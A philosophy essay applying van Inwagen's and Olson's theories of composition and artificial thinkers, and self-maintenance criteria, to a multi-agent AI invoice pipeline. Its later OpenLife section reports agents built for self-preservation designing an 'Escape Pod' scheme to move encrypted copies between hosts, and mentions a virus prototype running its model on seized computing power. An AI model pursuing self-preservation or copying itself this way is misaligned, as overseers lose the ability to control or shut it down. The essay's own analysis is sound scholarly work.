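Conni notes that this is close to John Locke's seventeenth-century view that the same animal is the same continued life passing through different particles of matter. Locke also believed that at any moment a distinct mass of matter occupies exactly the same place as the animal. Van Inwagen denies that there are such masses.

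The rule tells us when an organism survives only if we already know when a life continues. Gradual replacement of parts along a continuous path is usually a good sign, but it isn't sufficient. When an amoeba divides in two, the biological processes run on without a break. Conni sets out the options that Van Inwagen considers:

- **The old life continues in both halves.** All the descendants of an amoeba would then be scattered pieces of one organism. Van Inwagen rejects this because the pieces of an organism must keep interacting causally with one another.
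- **The old life continues in one half.** But the two halves are alike, so there is no reason to choose one over the other.
- **The old life ends and two new ones begin.** Van Inwagen accepts this, although he can't say at what point in the division it happens.

The same reasoning applies to a fertilised human egg, which stops existing when it first divides. Van Inwagen thinks the two resulting cells stick together without composing anything, so you were never a fertilised egg. An embryo becomes one organism only when the activity of its cells starts to constitute a single life, and he doesn't know exactly when that happens. For cells to compose an organism, he evidently requires much more than contact and a common origin.

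A cat can lose a leg and go on living, but Van Inwagen believes that a person goes where the brain goes. Atkinson explains that this is because the simples arranged as a brain hold the information that directs the rest of the life.

### Suspended and disrupted lives

Van Inwagen imagines cooling a healthy cat almost to absolute zero by some future technique that does no irreversible damage. Later someone thaws it, perhaps gives its heart a small electric shock, and the cat walks away. It seems obvious that this is the same cat that was frozen.

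He explains this by distinguishing two ways a life can stop. A life is *suspended* when its activity stops but the simples keep their properties and their relations to one another, because nothing disturbs them. It can begin again if someone supplies the necessary energy. A life is *disrupted* when the simples separate, as when a bomb goes off or a body decays at room temperature for about fifteen minutes. A disrupted life can never begin again. If someone later put every atom of the cat back in its old position, there would be a living cat, but it would have a new life and so would be a new cat.

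Real organisms come close to the frozen cat. Gilmore's *When do things die?* describes experiments from the early 1950s on tardigrades, tiny eight-legged animals that can survive drying out. Paul Becquerel cooled dried tardigrades to less than a twentieth of a degree above absolute zero and revived them after about two hours. Biologists call this condition *cryptobiosis*. Some have argued that metabolism only slows down during cryptobiosis, but James Clegg calculated that a thoroughly dried animal has too little water left for its proteins to work, so its metabolism must stop. Gilmore tentatively concludes that such an animal is neither alive nor dead. It performs none of the functions of life, but its organs and cells are intact, and it needs only warmth and water, not repair, to resume them.

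A suspended life need not resume, because whether an organism has died depends on the condition of the organism itself and not on its prospects. In one of Gilmore's examples, someone drops a cryptobiotic organism and it shatters. It dies when it shatters, not when it dried out. In another, a dried tardigrade is riding through space on a rock when all the surrounding stars explode. The radiation will certainly destroy the tardigrade before anything can revive it, but Gilmore thinks it hasn't yet died, because it is unharmed until the radiation arrives.

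Van Inwagen is inclined to say that the frozen cat is alive, because particles in it are still interacting, and he calls it a "living corpse". But he doesn't insist on this, and he also considers what follows if its life has stopped. His original answer would then awkwardly imply that there is no cat in the freezer. He therefore proposes amending it so that things compose something if and only if their activity constitutes *or results from* a life. On the amended answer, the simples in the freezer still compose the cat because nothing relevant about them is changing, and when they last changed, their activity constituted a life. The simples in a corpse frozen while decaying would not compose a whole in this way, because their last changes were those of decay.

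### Skowronski's copied cat

In *Cryptobiosis and Composition*, Skowronski finds a flaw in the amendment. Suppose a scientist uses an advanced printer to make an exact copy of the frozen cat. Under the amendment, the original's atoms compose a cat because they constituted a life when they last changed. The copy's atoms have never constituted a life, so they compose nothing, even though no one could tell the two apart by examining them.

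This violates a *duplication principle* that Van Inwagen accepts, which is closely related to the brickyard principle. Under this principle, if some things compose something, then any other things that match them perfectly, including in their relations to one another, also compose something.

A defender can reply that the copy doesn't match the original, because its atoms have a different past. Skowronski concedes that the amendment is consistent if matching includes matching histories, but he finds it odd that where atoms came from should determine whether they compose a cat, when their arrangement is the same. He has a point, because although we expect the past to affect *which* cat is in the freezer, it is harder to see why it should affect whether there is a cat there at all.

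Van Inwagen could reply that frozen organisms are alive. His original answer would then cover both cats unamended. But Skowronski points out that particles in a frozen corpse interact in the same small-scale ways as those in a frozen organism, and nobody thinks a frozen corpse is alive. The evidence that metabolism stops also counts against this reply. The reply would also make the copy alive, though the copy has never breathed or digested anything.

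One could instead extend the criterion so that things compose something when their activity constitutes a life or a cryptobiotic state. This gives the right result for both cats, but Skowronski thinks it seems ad hoc. It also fits badly with the original idea, because a cryptobiotic animal may be more like a corpse than a living thing, and Van Inwagen denies that corpses exist.

In the final version of Skowronski's preferred repair, things compose something if and only if they are *disposed* to engage in activity that constitutes a life. The atoms of both frozen cats have this disposition, just as salt in a jar is soluble even while it is dry. The test has to hold the present arrangement fixed. A cat's particles sorted into piles are not a cat, and neither is the raw material in the printer, yet both would pass a test that asked only whether they would constitute a life in suitable conditions,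 such as after someone put them together.

Van Inwagen leaves open what a disposition is and says that any good theory of dispositions will do. This is too permissive, because one of the theories he mentions says that a thing is disposed to do whatever it *can* do. A cat can lose a whisker, so all of a living cat's atoms except those in one whisker can constitute a life without the whisker's atoms. On this theory, they would already compose a slightly smaller cat, and there would be another such cat for each of the other whiskers.

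Skowronski's version needs a narrower list of suitable conditions. The list can include conditions such as warmth, water and a source of energy, but it must exclude removing or rebuilding anything. Gilmore's remark that a tardigrade revives without first being repaired suggests this limit. With that restriction, Skowronski's version explains the frozen cat better than Van Inwagen's amendment does.

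The original answer also needs no repair if an organism's existence can have gaps. Gilmore mentions Hoffman and Rosenkrantz, who hold that an organism stops being present when it enters suspended animation and is present again when it revives. On this view, neither the original nor the copy exists while frozen, so the duplication principle holds. When both thaw, there are two cats, and the old cat is the only one that has resumed the old life. The past then affects only which cat is which. This view implies that you wouldn't exist while you were in suspended animation, which Skowronski finds implausible and Van Inwagen is inclined to deny.

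### Questions to ask of any system

We can apply the criterion to two or more currently active things by asking the questions below. If any of the first five answers is no, the things compose nothing. If all five are yes, the sixth question identifies the parts of the whole, and the seventh applies if the activity later stops.

1. Is there one particular event that the activity of these things constitutes?
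2. If we observe an event of this kind at two times or places, is it reasonably clear whether it is the same event?
3. Do the event's own processes keep it going, without an outside driver such as a pump?
4. Is it impossible for the activity of these very things to constitute two events of this kind at once?
5. Would biologists count the event as a life?
6. Which things are caught up in the event, and which are merely inside it or nearby?
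7. Could the same activity start again with a supply of energy, or would someone first have to repair or reassemble something?

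## Applying the criterion as written to a computer system

Nobody seems to have published work applying Van Inwagen's criterion to systems with several AI components. The closest is a pair of papers by the philosopher Eric Olson on what a living or thinking computer would be. The argument below is therefore based directly on Van Inwagen's text, and uses Olson's papers where they overlap with it.

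### The verdict on the invoice system

Under the criterion as written, the nine components of the invoice system compose nothing. Two or more things compose something only if their activity constitutes a life, and no biologist would count Monday's run of 60 model calls as a life. We therefore don't need to ask whether the run is well individuated or keeps itself going.

The criterion also rules out the system's individual components. The worker behind call 47 ran on chips in a data centre, but no life goes on in a chip, so strictly there are no chips, only simples arranged chipwise. Noonan points out that the only way to create an artefact on this view would be to create a simple or a living organism. The engineers who built the invoice system therefore rearranged matter without creating a new object.

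Adding a person to the system doesn't make its parts compose anything. Suppose a clerk has to approve every payment above $5,000. The clerk is an organism and so exists under the criterion, but the combined activity of the clerk and the servers doesn't constitute a life.

Under Van Inwagen's criterion, a thermostat in Oslo, a chess program on a phone in Lima and a cash machine in Leeds that have never exchanged a signal also compose nothing. The parts of a laptop compose nothing either, whether it works or has been smashed. The verdict is the same for every system made only of computers, so we can't use it to judge whether one is more unified than another.

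A defender can reply that this result is correct, because there is no deep fact about how many computers there are. Pruss, in *Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity*, reaches that conclusion without mentioning Van Inwagen's criterion. He asks whether a laptop with a dual-core processor is one computer or two, and what we should say when someone glues two laptops together or links two machines over the internet so that they work as one. He compares this to tying three chairs side by side, which gives you either three chairs or a bench with twelve legs. If an insurance policy covers one computer and the glued laptops are destroyed, a court will have to decide how many computers they were, and examining them won't settle the question. Pruss may well be right, but the company still has to decide which components to test together, and the criterion doesn't help with that.

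### Events, copies and material things

Van Inwagen asks his question about material things, and few of the nine components are clearly material, though we have treated them all that way so far. A model call is an event in some hardware. A model's weights are information, which can exist in many copies at once, so deleting one copy needn't destroy it. An instance is a model at work on a task, which makes it more like a process than a thing. "Memory store" could mean either the records or the disk that holds them. These are such different kinds of thing that it seems odd to ask whether they compose something.

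We could repair the question by asking only about events. The 60 calls may well make up one longer event, Monday's run, just as moves make up a game of chess. The life answer doesn't rule this out, because it is about when material things compose something. But it isn't obvious that an event could decide to pay a bill.

Alternatively, we could consider the hardware each component runs on instead of the component itself. That gives us material objects to apply the criterion to, but they keep changing as a worker's calls move from one machine to another. Arbel and colleagues remark that AI entities have little physical continuity, so they prefer to identify these entities by psychological features, as some philosophers do with persons.

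Before we can apply any test of composition, we have to decide whether we are asking about patterns of information, events or hardware. Olson examines this choice in his earlier paper.

### Olson on living programs

Olson (1997), in *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, responds to computer scientists who hoped to create organisms by programming. C. G. Langton, a founder of the field of artificial life, wanted to build models so lifelike that they would stop being models and become examples of life. Olson replies that there can't be life without living things. If a researcher points at a pulsating shape on the screen and says "That is alive", we should ask what "that" is, where it is and what it is made of.

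The answer Olson heard most often was that the organism is an abstract pattern of information, like a program. He objects that patterns don't change. If you corrupt a program, you alter only one copy, and the program itself still runs elsewhere as before. Living things grow, metabolise and die, so calling a program alive is like calling the species *Elephas maximus* a living thing in addition to the individual elephants.

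Olson also argues that even if patterns could be alive, there would have to be living hardware too. A real elephant realises patterns at least as lifelike as any program, so if patterns could be alive, there would be purely informational elephants. But there is obviously also a five-ton elephant that eats 300 pounds of vegetation a day. We should therefore expect a computer that realises a living pattern to contain a living physical thing too, related to that pattern as the five-ton elephant is to its own.

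Van Inwagen also argues that complexity isn't enough to make an electronic event in a computer a living organism. An elephant's metabolism is at least as complex as anything going on in a computer, so if complexity were enough, there would be two elephants wherever we thought there was one, the animal and its metabolism. And since an elephant's metabolism can't exist without an elephant, a living process in a computer ought to come with a living piece of hardware.

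These arguments rest on an analogy with elephants, so they show what people who believe in living patterns or processes should expect, but don't prove it. Someone who accepts Van Inwagen's answer doesn't need the analogy for events, because on that answer, if the activity of certain atoms in a server constitutes a life, those atoms compose something.

Such an organism would be very odd. Olson describes a spidery thing of metal and silicon that you could see if you opened the computer. It could move only by taking over more of the hardware or giving some up, and when the program stopped it would die and leave a "wiry corpse". He still thinks this is the most defensible version of the idea.

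Olson considers one way to avoid it. Some researchers seem to believe that their organisms live in a separate world with its own physics, which the program creates. He asks why we should believe this if we don't believe that Tolkien created a planet of elves and goblins by writing *The Hobbit*. A program describes its world in far more detail than a novel does, but that doesn't help, because a more detailed description is less likely to be true of anything.

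### Could a life be electronic?

The literal verdict on the invoice system depends on the assumption that nothing electronic is a life, which some of Olson's opponents would deny. Langton argued that any definition broad enough to cover all known biological life will also cover certain computer processes. If he is right, biologists can't consistently exclude those processes, and Van Inwagen, who defers to biologists about what a life is, would have to accept them as lives too. Brian Keeley, another defender of artificial life, stressed that the computer is a physical machine and that its physical properties are what make its behaviour relevant to biology.

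Olson gives the best version of this position. Lifeless atoms make up a bacterium because they are caught up in a special kind of chemical event. Perhaps an electronic event of similar structure and complexity could unite atoms of metal and silicon in the same way. Biologists would then have to recognise a division between chemical and electronic life more basic than the one between cells with and without a nucleus. Olson calls this idea bold but "not obviously absurd".

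Langton's argument is too quick, however, because we can easily describe life in a way that includes organisms and excludes ordinary computers. Olson (2019), in *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence*, follows Van Inwagen in describing a life as a biological process that takes in particles, builds them into a complicated biochemical structure and eventually expels them in a more broken-down state. A server takes in electricity and gives off heat, but it mostly keeps the atoms it was built with. Langton could object that the word "biochemical" assumes what is in dispute. Even without that word, the server doesn't fit the description, because it doesn't build itself out of what it takes in. A defender might reply that an electronic organism feeds on circuits, taking over idle ones and later releasing them. This fits Olson's description, but it stretches the idea of feeding considerably,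 since the circuits were already there in working order.

To overturn the verdict on the invoice system, someone would first have to find a suitable event in the hardware, not just one that the program represents. As critics of artificial life point out, a virtual furnace isn't hot. They would then have to say which circuits are caught up in the event and when each one drops out. Finally, they would have to persuade biologists to class the event with the metabolism of bacteria rather than with flames and fountains. This would be difficult even for a program written to imitate an organism, and the invoice system's calls produce text about bills. But if someone succeeded, the criterion would begin to distinguish some computer systems from others.

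### Olson on thinking computers

A system might think without being alive, and Olson's 2019 paper is about what would do the thinking. He observes that philosophers have argued at length over whether anything a computer does could count as thought, but have hardly asked which object would have the thoughts. He believes there would have to be one, because if thought could go on in a computer without a thinker, it could do so in a human being too, and we would have no grounds for believing that we exist.

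Olson compares five candidates for what the thinker is, which we can apply to the planner in the invoice system. He prefers the *hardware view*, on which the thinker is the computer or some part of it. This matches his belief that human thinkers are organisms. But many people think you can create a thinker by starting the right program, destroy it by erasing the data, and move it to another machine by sending the data there. You can't create, destroy or move a piece of metal and silicon in these ways. On the hardware view, a machine that runs an intelligent program for an hour is intelligent only for that hour.

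Olson can accept this, because he rejects the popular theory that a thinker lasts only as long as its psychology continues. It is harder to accept for a pipeline, because if the planner's ten calls run on ten machines, the hardware view implies that there are up to ten brief thinkers, none of which thinks through the whole plan.

The *constitution view* is that the thinker is made of the same matter as the computer but is a different object, as some philosophers say of a statue and its clay. Erasing the data can then destroy the thinker without destroying the computer. Olson imagines God creating a computer with its program already running and annihilating both a year later. The computer and the thinker would then have the same physical properties, surroundings and history, yet only one of them would think. The computer would be what philosophers call a zombie, an unconscious thing physically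 identical to a conscious one. Olson expects few believers in artificial intelligence to welcome that.

Olson says the *program view*, that the program itself thinks, is impossible to take seriously if "program" means the sequence of instructions that many computers can run. Such a sequence exists as soon as someone writes it, so there could be artificial thinkers in a world without computers. It can also run on two machines at once, and the same thinker might then be both happy and not happy. In the invoice system, the planner and the four workers run the same model. If the model were the thinker, the same thinker would both have finished and not have finished reading an invoice.

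On the *bundle view*, the thinker is the collection of electronic events that happen when the program runs. Such events begin at the right time and can change. But Olson thinks events are things that objects do, so saying that a bundle of thoughts thinks is like saying that dances dance. He allows that this would not be a mistake if all objects, even stones, were really processes, but he considers such theories poorly understood.

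The last candidate belongs to a theory of that sort, on which objects have parts in time as well as in space, so that Barry Manilow's adolescence is a part of him just as his nose is. On this *temporal-parts view*, the thinker is the stretch of the computer's existence during which the program runs, or several such stretches from different computers joined together. This would suit a planner whose calls move between data centres. But if a stretch of a computer thinks, the computer also counts as thinking during that time. When the thinker wonders what will happen once someone transfers the data, the computer is therefore a second being wondering the same thing, although only the thinker will move to another machine.

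Van Inwagen can't accept any of the five views. He thinks there are no computers, and he doesn't allow two objects to share all their matter. Programs and events aren't material things, and he denies that objects are stretched out in time. The hardware view is closest to his own, but he could accept it only if the hardware were alive.

### Where would an artificial thinker end?

Suppose the hardware view is right and something in the data centre thinks when the planner runs. Some atoms must be parts of that thing and others not, though a few may be borderline. On Van Inwagen's principle, an atom is part of an organism if it is caught up in the organism's life. A server has no life, so we need another principle to determine which atoms are parts of the thing that thinks.

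The best substitute Olson can think of is that something is part of an artificial thinker at a given time if and only if it is *directly involved* in the thinker's thinking at that time. The keyboard isn't involved, and the power supply seems to be involved only indirectly. That leaves some circuits and wires weighing an ounce or two.

If anything in the invoice system is directly involved in thinking, it is the chips that calculate the planner's next token. Whether the workers' chips are too depends on whose thinking we mean. If the thinker is the planner, a worker is like a colleague who sends in a report, but if the thinker is the whole system, a worker's calculations are as directly involved as the planner's. We have to pick out a thinker before we can use the principle to find its parts, so we can't use it to find out which thinkers there are. Van Inwagen's principle has the same form,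 but a cat's life is well individuated, so we can pick it out first. It is much less clear how to pick out one stretch of thinking in a pipeline.

When a worker needs a record from the memory store, the harness copies it from a disk into the worker's context. The copy on the chip is then directly involved in whatever thinking goes on, but the disk seems no more involved than a notebook you have just read from. So the memory store would not be part of the thinker, which is strange because a false record in it may have caused the wrong payment. We could count the disk as a part while the software is reading it, but it would then join and leave the thinker every time a worker looked something up.

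Philosophers disagree even about whether the power supply is part of the system. Olson leaves it out. Pruss, in a puzzle about a robot called Robby, argues that a battery is as crucial to a robot as a heart is to us. He imagines an off switch that pushes the battery out, and concludes that Robby would stop existing when someone used it. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) describes a simpler case in which a battery, a copper wire and a bulb socket are together disposed to light any bulb that someone screws in, which none of them could do alone. The battery contributes as much as the wire there, and leaving it out because it "only" supplies power would be arbitrary.

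Olson himself doubts that "directly involved" has a clear meaning. He asks which atoms are directly involved in someone's walking, and suspects that there is no principled answer. He finds a worse problem in extending the principle to particular mental activities. Seeing and remembering use different parts of the brain, so the thing that sees your face would not be the thing that remembers your name. Similarly, nothing in the invoice system could both plan a payment and check it, because planning and checking are different calculations on different circuits. The principle also implies that your hands aren't parts of you, and that most of your brain isn't either, apart from the signalling parts of nerve cells.

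The criterion also leaves open whether the parts of a thinker have to affect one another. Blackmon (2010), in *Minds and Material Composition*, imagines separating the neurons of a brain and having a master computer fire each one exactly when it would have fired anyway. If the pattern of firing is enough for thought, neurons in different people's heads that happen to fire in the right pattern also make up minds. If the neurons have to signal to one another, whether there is a thought depends on where each signal came from, even though the source doesn't change how any neuron behaves. Engineers could create a similar case by recording the input to each of Monday's 60 calls and replaying the calls separately. The calculations could be the same, but nothing would pass between the components. Van Inwagen would presumably say that the signals matter, since he thinks composition depends on how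 things are causally related.

Researchers who study artificial agents have met the same difficulty. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) recounts that Orseau and Ring left open which part of a system is the agent. They suggested choosing a "heart" pattern in a simulated world, giving a score of 1 while it exists and 0 afterwards, and counting whatever protects it as the agent. The 2017 work favors letting the system's own dynamics determine which patterns are agents, so that nobody outside chooses. If engineers chose the heart of the invoice system, one might pick the memory store and another the planner's instructions, and they could identify different agents.

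Olson also considers a *relaxed attitude*, on which none of this matters. The chips think, the whole server thinks, and so does the server together with the desk it stands on. Only convention picks one of them out as "the" thinker. This view requires universalism, and it makes thinking very unlike mass or shape, which vary with where we draw an object's boundary. Olson believes the most likely explanation would be that there are no hard facts about what thinks, only facts about when it is useful to say that something does. The difference between a thermostat and a person would then be one of degree. He objects that this makes the question of artificial intelligence uninteresting. That is a fair objection for someone who wants to know whether a machine is conscious, but it doesn't matter to a company that only wants to predict what its invoice system will do.

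### Calls arranged agentwise

Van Inwagen's paraphrases might let us keep talking about agents without believing that the system exists. Talk of chairs can be true because simples are arranged chairwise, and similarly "the system wants to pay the invoice" might be true because some calls are arranged *agentwise*. Calls are events, so strictly the paraphrase should refer to simples whose activity makes up calls arranged in this way.

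This works well for "the system paid $9,000", because many simples could make a payment together, just as they could hold up a sitter. Wanting is harder to handle this way, because Van Inwagen holds that simples can't think together. If wanting to pay is a kind of thinking in his sense, a single lifeless thing would have to want to pay, and his answer rules that out.

To avoid this, he has to deny that any lifeless computer system wants anything in that sense. Together, his criterion and his argument from thinking commit him to that denial, which is a strong conclusion to reach without examining a computer. Functionalists, who hold that a state is mental because of what it does and not what it is made of, will start instead from the claim that a computer could think. They will conclude that either many things can share in thinking or life isn't the only thing that unites parts. Van Inwagen's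 argument gives them no independent reason to change their view.

Pruss reaches a similar denial by a different argument, based on counting. He imagines ten computers that run the same intelligent program on the same input, while an eleventh corrects any that strays from the rest. If none ever strays, he sees a good case for counting ten intelligent programs and also for counting one. He thinks the number of persons must be an objective fact, and takes such puzzles as evidence that computers are probably not persons.

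"Wants" can also have a weaker meaning. *Extended Intelligence* defines intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks, and we could define wanting similarly. "The invoice system wants to pay" would then mean roughly that if one way of paying is blocked, the system's calls will tend to find another. Van Inwagen has no reason to deny that many simples can have such a disposition together, as the simples arranged as a battery, wire and socket do. This is enough for Arbel and colleagues, who care only whether AI systems act like competent, goal-seeking agents that respond to incentives. With this weaker meaning, the paraphrase succeeds, and "the invoice system wants to pay" can be true without a thinker.

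Merricks (2014), in *Comments on Van Inwagen’s “Inside and Outside the Ontology Room”*, denies that such sentences are true. He holds that people who say they sat on a chair are saying something false. By the same reasoning, it would be false that the system wants to pay, even if it is useful to say so. An auditor needn't take sides, because Van Inwagen and Merricks can agree about what the simples did on Monday.

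But an auditor can't use the paraphrase to work out how many agents were involved. We can usually count chairs by counting separate groups of simples, but groups of calls arranged agentwise may overlap. All 60 calls might be arranged agentwise, and so might the ten calls made by each of the six instances, which could give us one agent, six or seven. To choose between these numbers, we would have to say what "agentwise" means. This is harder than Tallant's already hard question about when simples are arranged chairwise, because we can at least recognize a chair when we see one.

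## Testing a pipeline for self-maintenance instead of life

Van Inwagen's criterion has the same result for every system made only of computers, so we can't use it to compare them. One way to repair it is to drop the requirement that biologists would recognise a life and keep the other requirements. On this *adapted criterion*, parts form one system if and only if their activity makes up a single process that keeps itself going, whatever the parts are made of. As with a life, it must be reasonably clear when we are seeing the same process again, and the activity of the same parts can't make up two such processes at once.

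Van Inwagen hasn't proposed replacing life with self-maintenance and would probably reject the change, since his reasons for believing in composite things were reasons for believing in organisms. The adapted criterion also doesn't answer the Special Composition Question, because it allows the parts to be running programs or people doing their jobs. We should judge it by how well it distinguishes unified systems from other systems.

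### Processes that rebuild one another

Whether a pipeline passes this test depends largely on what counts as a process keeping itself going. Conni allows that a flame does this. That is right in one sense, because the heat of a candle flame melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, but the flame does not repair the wick.

*Life as Plasmas* (2026) traces a stricter idea to Stuart Kauffman, who in 2000 described a cycle in which a structure channels energy into work, and that work rebuilds the structure. A car engine completes only half of this cycle. The cylinder directs the burning gas against the piston, but the gas doesn't build or mend the cylinder. In a living cell, the membrane holds in the chemicals whose reactions make new membrane. Moreno and Mossio later extended the idea to whole networks, in which each structure depends on the others for its upkeep. According to *Life as Plasmas*,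 this mutual upkeep distinguishes a cell from a flame.

Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, states the idea of self-maintenance as two conditions taken from the enactive school in cognitive science. A system has *operational closure* when its processes produce and sustain one another. If A sustains B, B sustains C and C sustains A, the three form a closed system, as a plant's roots, stem and leaves do. A system is *precarious* when each of its processes would stop or run down without the others. A crystal isn't precarious, because once formed it lasts without doing anything.

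A system with closure can still depend on things outside it. A plant needs sunlight but does nothing to keep the sun going, so the sun is an *enabling condition* and not a part of the plant. This distinction helps us find a system's boundary, which we can't do just by watching its behaviour. Figà-Talamanca argues in *From AI to Octopi and Back* that an octopus's tentacles meet a well-known set of conditions for agency (interactivity, autonomy and adaptivity), although we can make sense of their behaviour only by reference to the whole animal. The closure condition correctly counts a tentacle as part of the octopus, because the rest of the octopus feeds it and keeps it alive.

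### Lewis-Martin's groups

Lewis-Martin asks which groups of people are agents in their own right. He argues that such a group must be an individual, which means being closed and precarious. It must also be the source of its actions and act according to goals or norms. Its members needn't believe in the group or know its purpose, and machines can do some of the work.

Lewis-Martin's first example comes from the philosopher Raimo Tuomela. John and Jane agree to paint their house together, and Tuomela counts them as a group agent because they accept that they are one. Lewis-Martin disagrees, because if John hurts himself, Jane can carry on painting. He would count them if they set up a painting company in which John finds the jobs and Jane does the painting, because the company would fail if either of them stopped and nobody took over the role. He thinks a university clearly qualifies, since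 its teachers, administrators, managers and students all depend on one another. He also counts a human chain that forms on a beach to get a lifebelt to a struggling swimmer, even though it lasts only until the rescue is over.

"Sustain" has two senses in these examples. A university can replace its parts because its managers hire lecturers and its governing body appoints managers. The rescuers on the beach only hold one another in place. If one of them leaves, the chain doesn't produce another rescuer.

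If parts only had to keep one another working, a garden fountain that recirculates its own water would also pass the test. The pump moves the water, and many pumps overheat and fail when no water runs through them. But Van Inwagen used the fountain as an example of something that doesn't maintain itself, so a test that adapts his criterion needs a stricter requirement. From here on, one part *restores* another only if it can repair, restart or replace it after it fails.

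The boundary of a group is also harder to draw than Lewis-Martin suggests. He counts students as parts of a university but doesn't count customers as parts of a business, although many businesses work as hard to keep customers as universities do to recruit students. Asking which things restore which others will still leave some borderline cases.

### What restores what in the invoice system

We can test a pipeline in four steps:

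1. List its components.
2. For each component, record which of the others can restore it.
3. Imagine removing the component, and note what stops and whether the rest can put it back.
4. Mark everything that comes from outside.

The description of the invoice system left out repairs. Let us suppose the planner can start a new worker whenever one fails, and no other component can restart anything.

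| Component | Who or what restores it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The company's staff | The workers finish their current tasks and get no more |
| Four workers | The planner | The planner starts new ones and the run continues |
| Checker | The company that provides its model | Nothing checks the payments |
| Payments tool | The payment provider | No invoice gets paid |
| Search tool | The search provider | The workers can't look anything up |
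| Memory store | The company's staff, from a backup | New workers start without the earlier records |

Electricity, computers, model weights, money and the invoices themselves all come from outside.

Now draw an arrow from one component to another whenever the first can restore the second. A set of two or more components $S$ is closed only if we can get from any member to any other by following arrows that stay inside $S$. If $x \to_S^{*} y$ means that there is such a route from $x$ to $y$, the condition is

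$$\forall x, y \in S\,(x \ne y \Rightarrow x \to_S^{*} y)$$

The invoice system has only four arrows, one from the planner to each worker. None leads back to the planner, so no group of two or more of the nine components forms a closed set. The memory store isn't precarious either, because its records stay on the disk whether or not anything reads them. On the adapted criterion, then, the nine components aren't one system, and neither are the planner and its workers.

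This version of closure is a little too strict for animals. It excludes a cat's whiskers, which the cat regrows but which don't restore anything. We should therefore count anything a closed core restores as a further part. A spider's web would then be part of the spider that mends it, which Van Inwagen would certainly deny. The invoice system still fails the test because it has no closed core.

An engineer could give a pipeline a closed core with fairly little work, by adding a small supervisor program that restarts the planner whenever it crashes and having the planner do the same for the supervisor. These two programs would form the core, with the four workers as further parts. But they restart each other from files they can't replace, on a machine they can't repair. If we add the files and the machine to the list of components, the closed core no longer includes everything the programs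 need, and staff have to restore the rest. Whether a pipeline counts as self-maintaining therefore depends heavily on how finely we list its components. This matters much less for a cat, because its cells rebuild most of their own material.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, reach a similar verdict on language models by asking whether they sustain themselves the way a bacterium does. A bacterium makes its own membrane and the chemicals inside it, so some substances are good for it and others bad. It swims towards the sugar it needs. A language model depends on people for its existence and upkeep. Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard even to say what the system would be. It could be the text the model is processing, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is running.

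They accept that memory, planning and tools give a model more influence over what it does next, but they don't think this makes it an individual. In *Incorporating Machine-Others*, Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) reach the same conclusion for a period when products that carry out whole tasks have become common. The agreement isn't independent evidence, since Barandiaran worked on both papers and helped write the definition of agency they apply.

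### Can an AI agent earn its keep?

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six AI agents that, unlike the invoice system, were meant to maintain themselves. Each agent was a language model surrounded by programs that organised its memory, watched for messages and built tools it lacked. Every model call cost the agent money, and the researchers treated an agent as dead once it had used up its budget. They also removed a standard instruction that told the model not to pursue self-preservation, and instead described the model as artificial life living in the real world.

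None of the agents earned enough to keep running after a starting balance of $600 ran out, so the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85 an agent called sami sold a book of its essays for $5. People also set up the agents' accounts and repaired failures. Masumori and colleagues blame the result partly on the agents, which were much better at solving assigned problems than at finding useful ones, and partly on websites that require phone numbers and proof that the user is human.

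A shorter commercial test had a similar outcome. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes giving seven leading models $300, a computer and 72 hours each to make as much money as possible. They sent strangers invoices for $12,431 and earned nothing. Three days is a short time to start a business, so this adds only a little to the evidence from OpenLife.

The results of both tests apply to particular systems in 2026 and don't establish a permanent limit. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 467* on a research prototype of a computer virus that runs its AI model on computing power it has taken over. Software can therefore obtain at least some of its own supplies.

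If agents learn to support themselves, the unit that maintains itself may be larger than one agent. The OpenLife agents designed a scheme called Escape Pod, in which the group must agree that an agent's host machine has failed before an encrypted copy of the agent can move elsewhere. If the scheme worked, agents would restore one another, and the group would be the closed core.

### Animals need outside help too

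It may seem unfair to fail the invoice system for relying on electricity and staff, since a pet cat also relies on its owner for food and on a vet to treat broken bones.

The objection is right that a pipeline's need for outside electricity doesn't count against it any more than a plant's need for sunlight does. *A Matter of Time* (2026) explains that organisms are open to energy and matter, and that they are distinctive because they produce and repair the structures that keep them going. A whirlpool also depends on a flow from outside, but it doesn't repair the riverbed that shapes it.

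Repairs by staff are a more serious problem. When a vet sets a cat's broken leg, the cat's own cells knit the bone together, but when staff restore the planner from a backup, the planner contributes nothing to its own recovery. The difference is one of degree, because surgeons also fit artificial heart valves, which the body can't make. But an animal does most of its own upkeep, whereas outsiders restore five of the invoice system's nine components and supply everything the planner needs to restart the other four.

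If the staff belong to the loop because the system saves the company money that pays them, then the loop also includes the company's sales, its managers and its other departments. In that case the company is what maintains itself, and the invoice system is one of its replaceable parts.

An agent that earned its own income would have a stronger claim to maintain itself. Paying a data centre for a working machine is much like a university paying a builder to mend its roof. If the university's payment counts as self-maintenance, the agent's should too. This is why the OpenLife experiment matters, even though its agents earned far less than they cost to run.

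### Is Tuesday's run the same process as Monday's?

The invoice system does not maintain itself, but a future pipeline might, so the other two marks are still worth testing. The first is whether the process is well individuated.

Tuesday's workers start with fresh contexts and Monday's memory store. We could describe this as one process that stopped overnight or as a second process that uses the first one's records. Someone who had read every log could still be unsure which description to choose, just as someone who knew everything about two candles could be unsure whether the first flame had survived in the second.

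This question arises each time an OpenLife agent starts, when the software gives the model text files about who the agent is and how it should act. In its logs, one agent, Sami, described a self without memories reading its predecessor's diary and reconstructing "me" from it. Sami later rewrote its description of itself as a message to the next self to wake up. Masumori and colleagues don't take this as proof of a stable identity, and they are right, because a new agent given the same diary could write the same thing.

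A company could adopt a rule that any run using Monday's memory store continues Monday's process. Olympic officials do something similar when a torch goes out: they relight it from a spare flame that also comes from Olympia and count it as the same flame. The company's rule would make counting easy, but the runs would be one process because the company had decided so. A cat's life continues without any such decision, because the cat's own activity on Monday keeps it alive until Tuesday.

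### Two customers for the same calls

Suppose the invoice system's checker also checks payments for another company. This doesn't violate jealousy, because the two collections of components only overlap, like conjoined twins who share an organ. The two companies share a model, but each has its own calls, and their other components are different.

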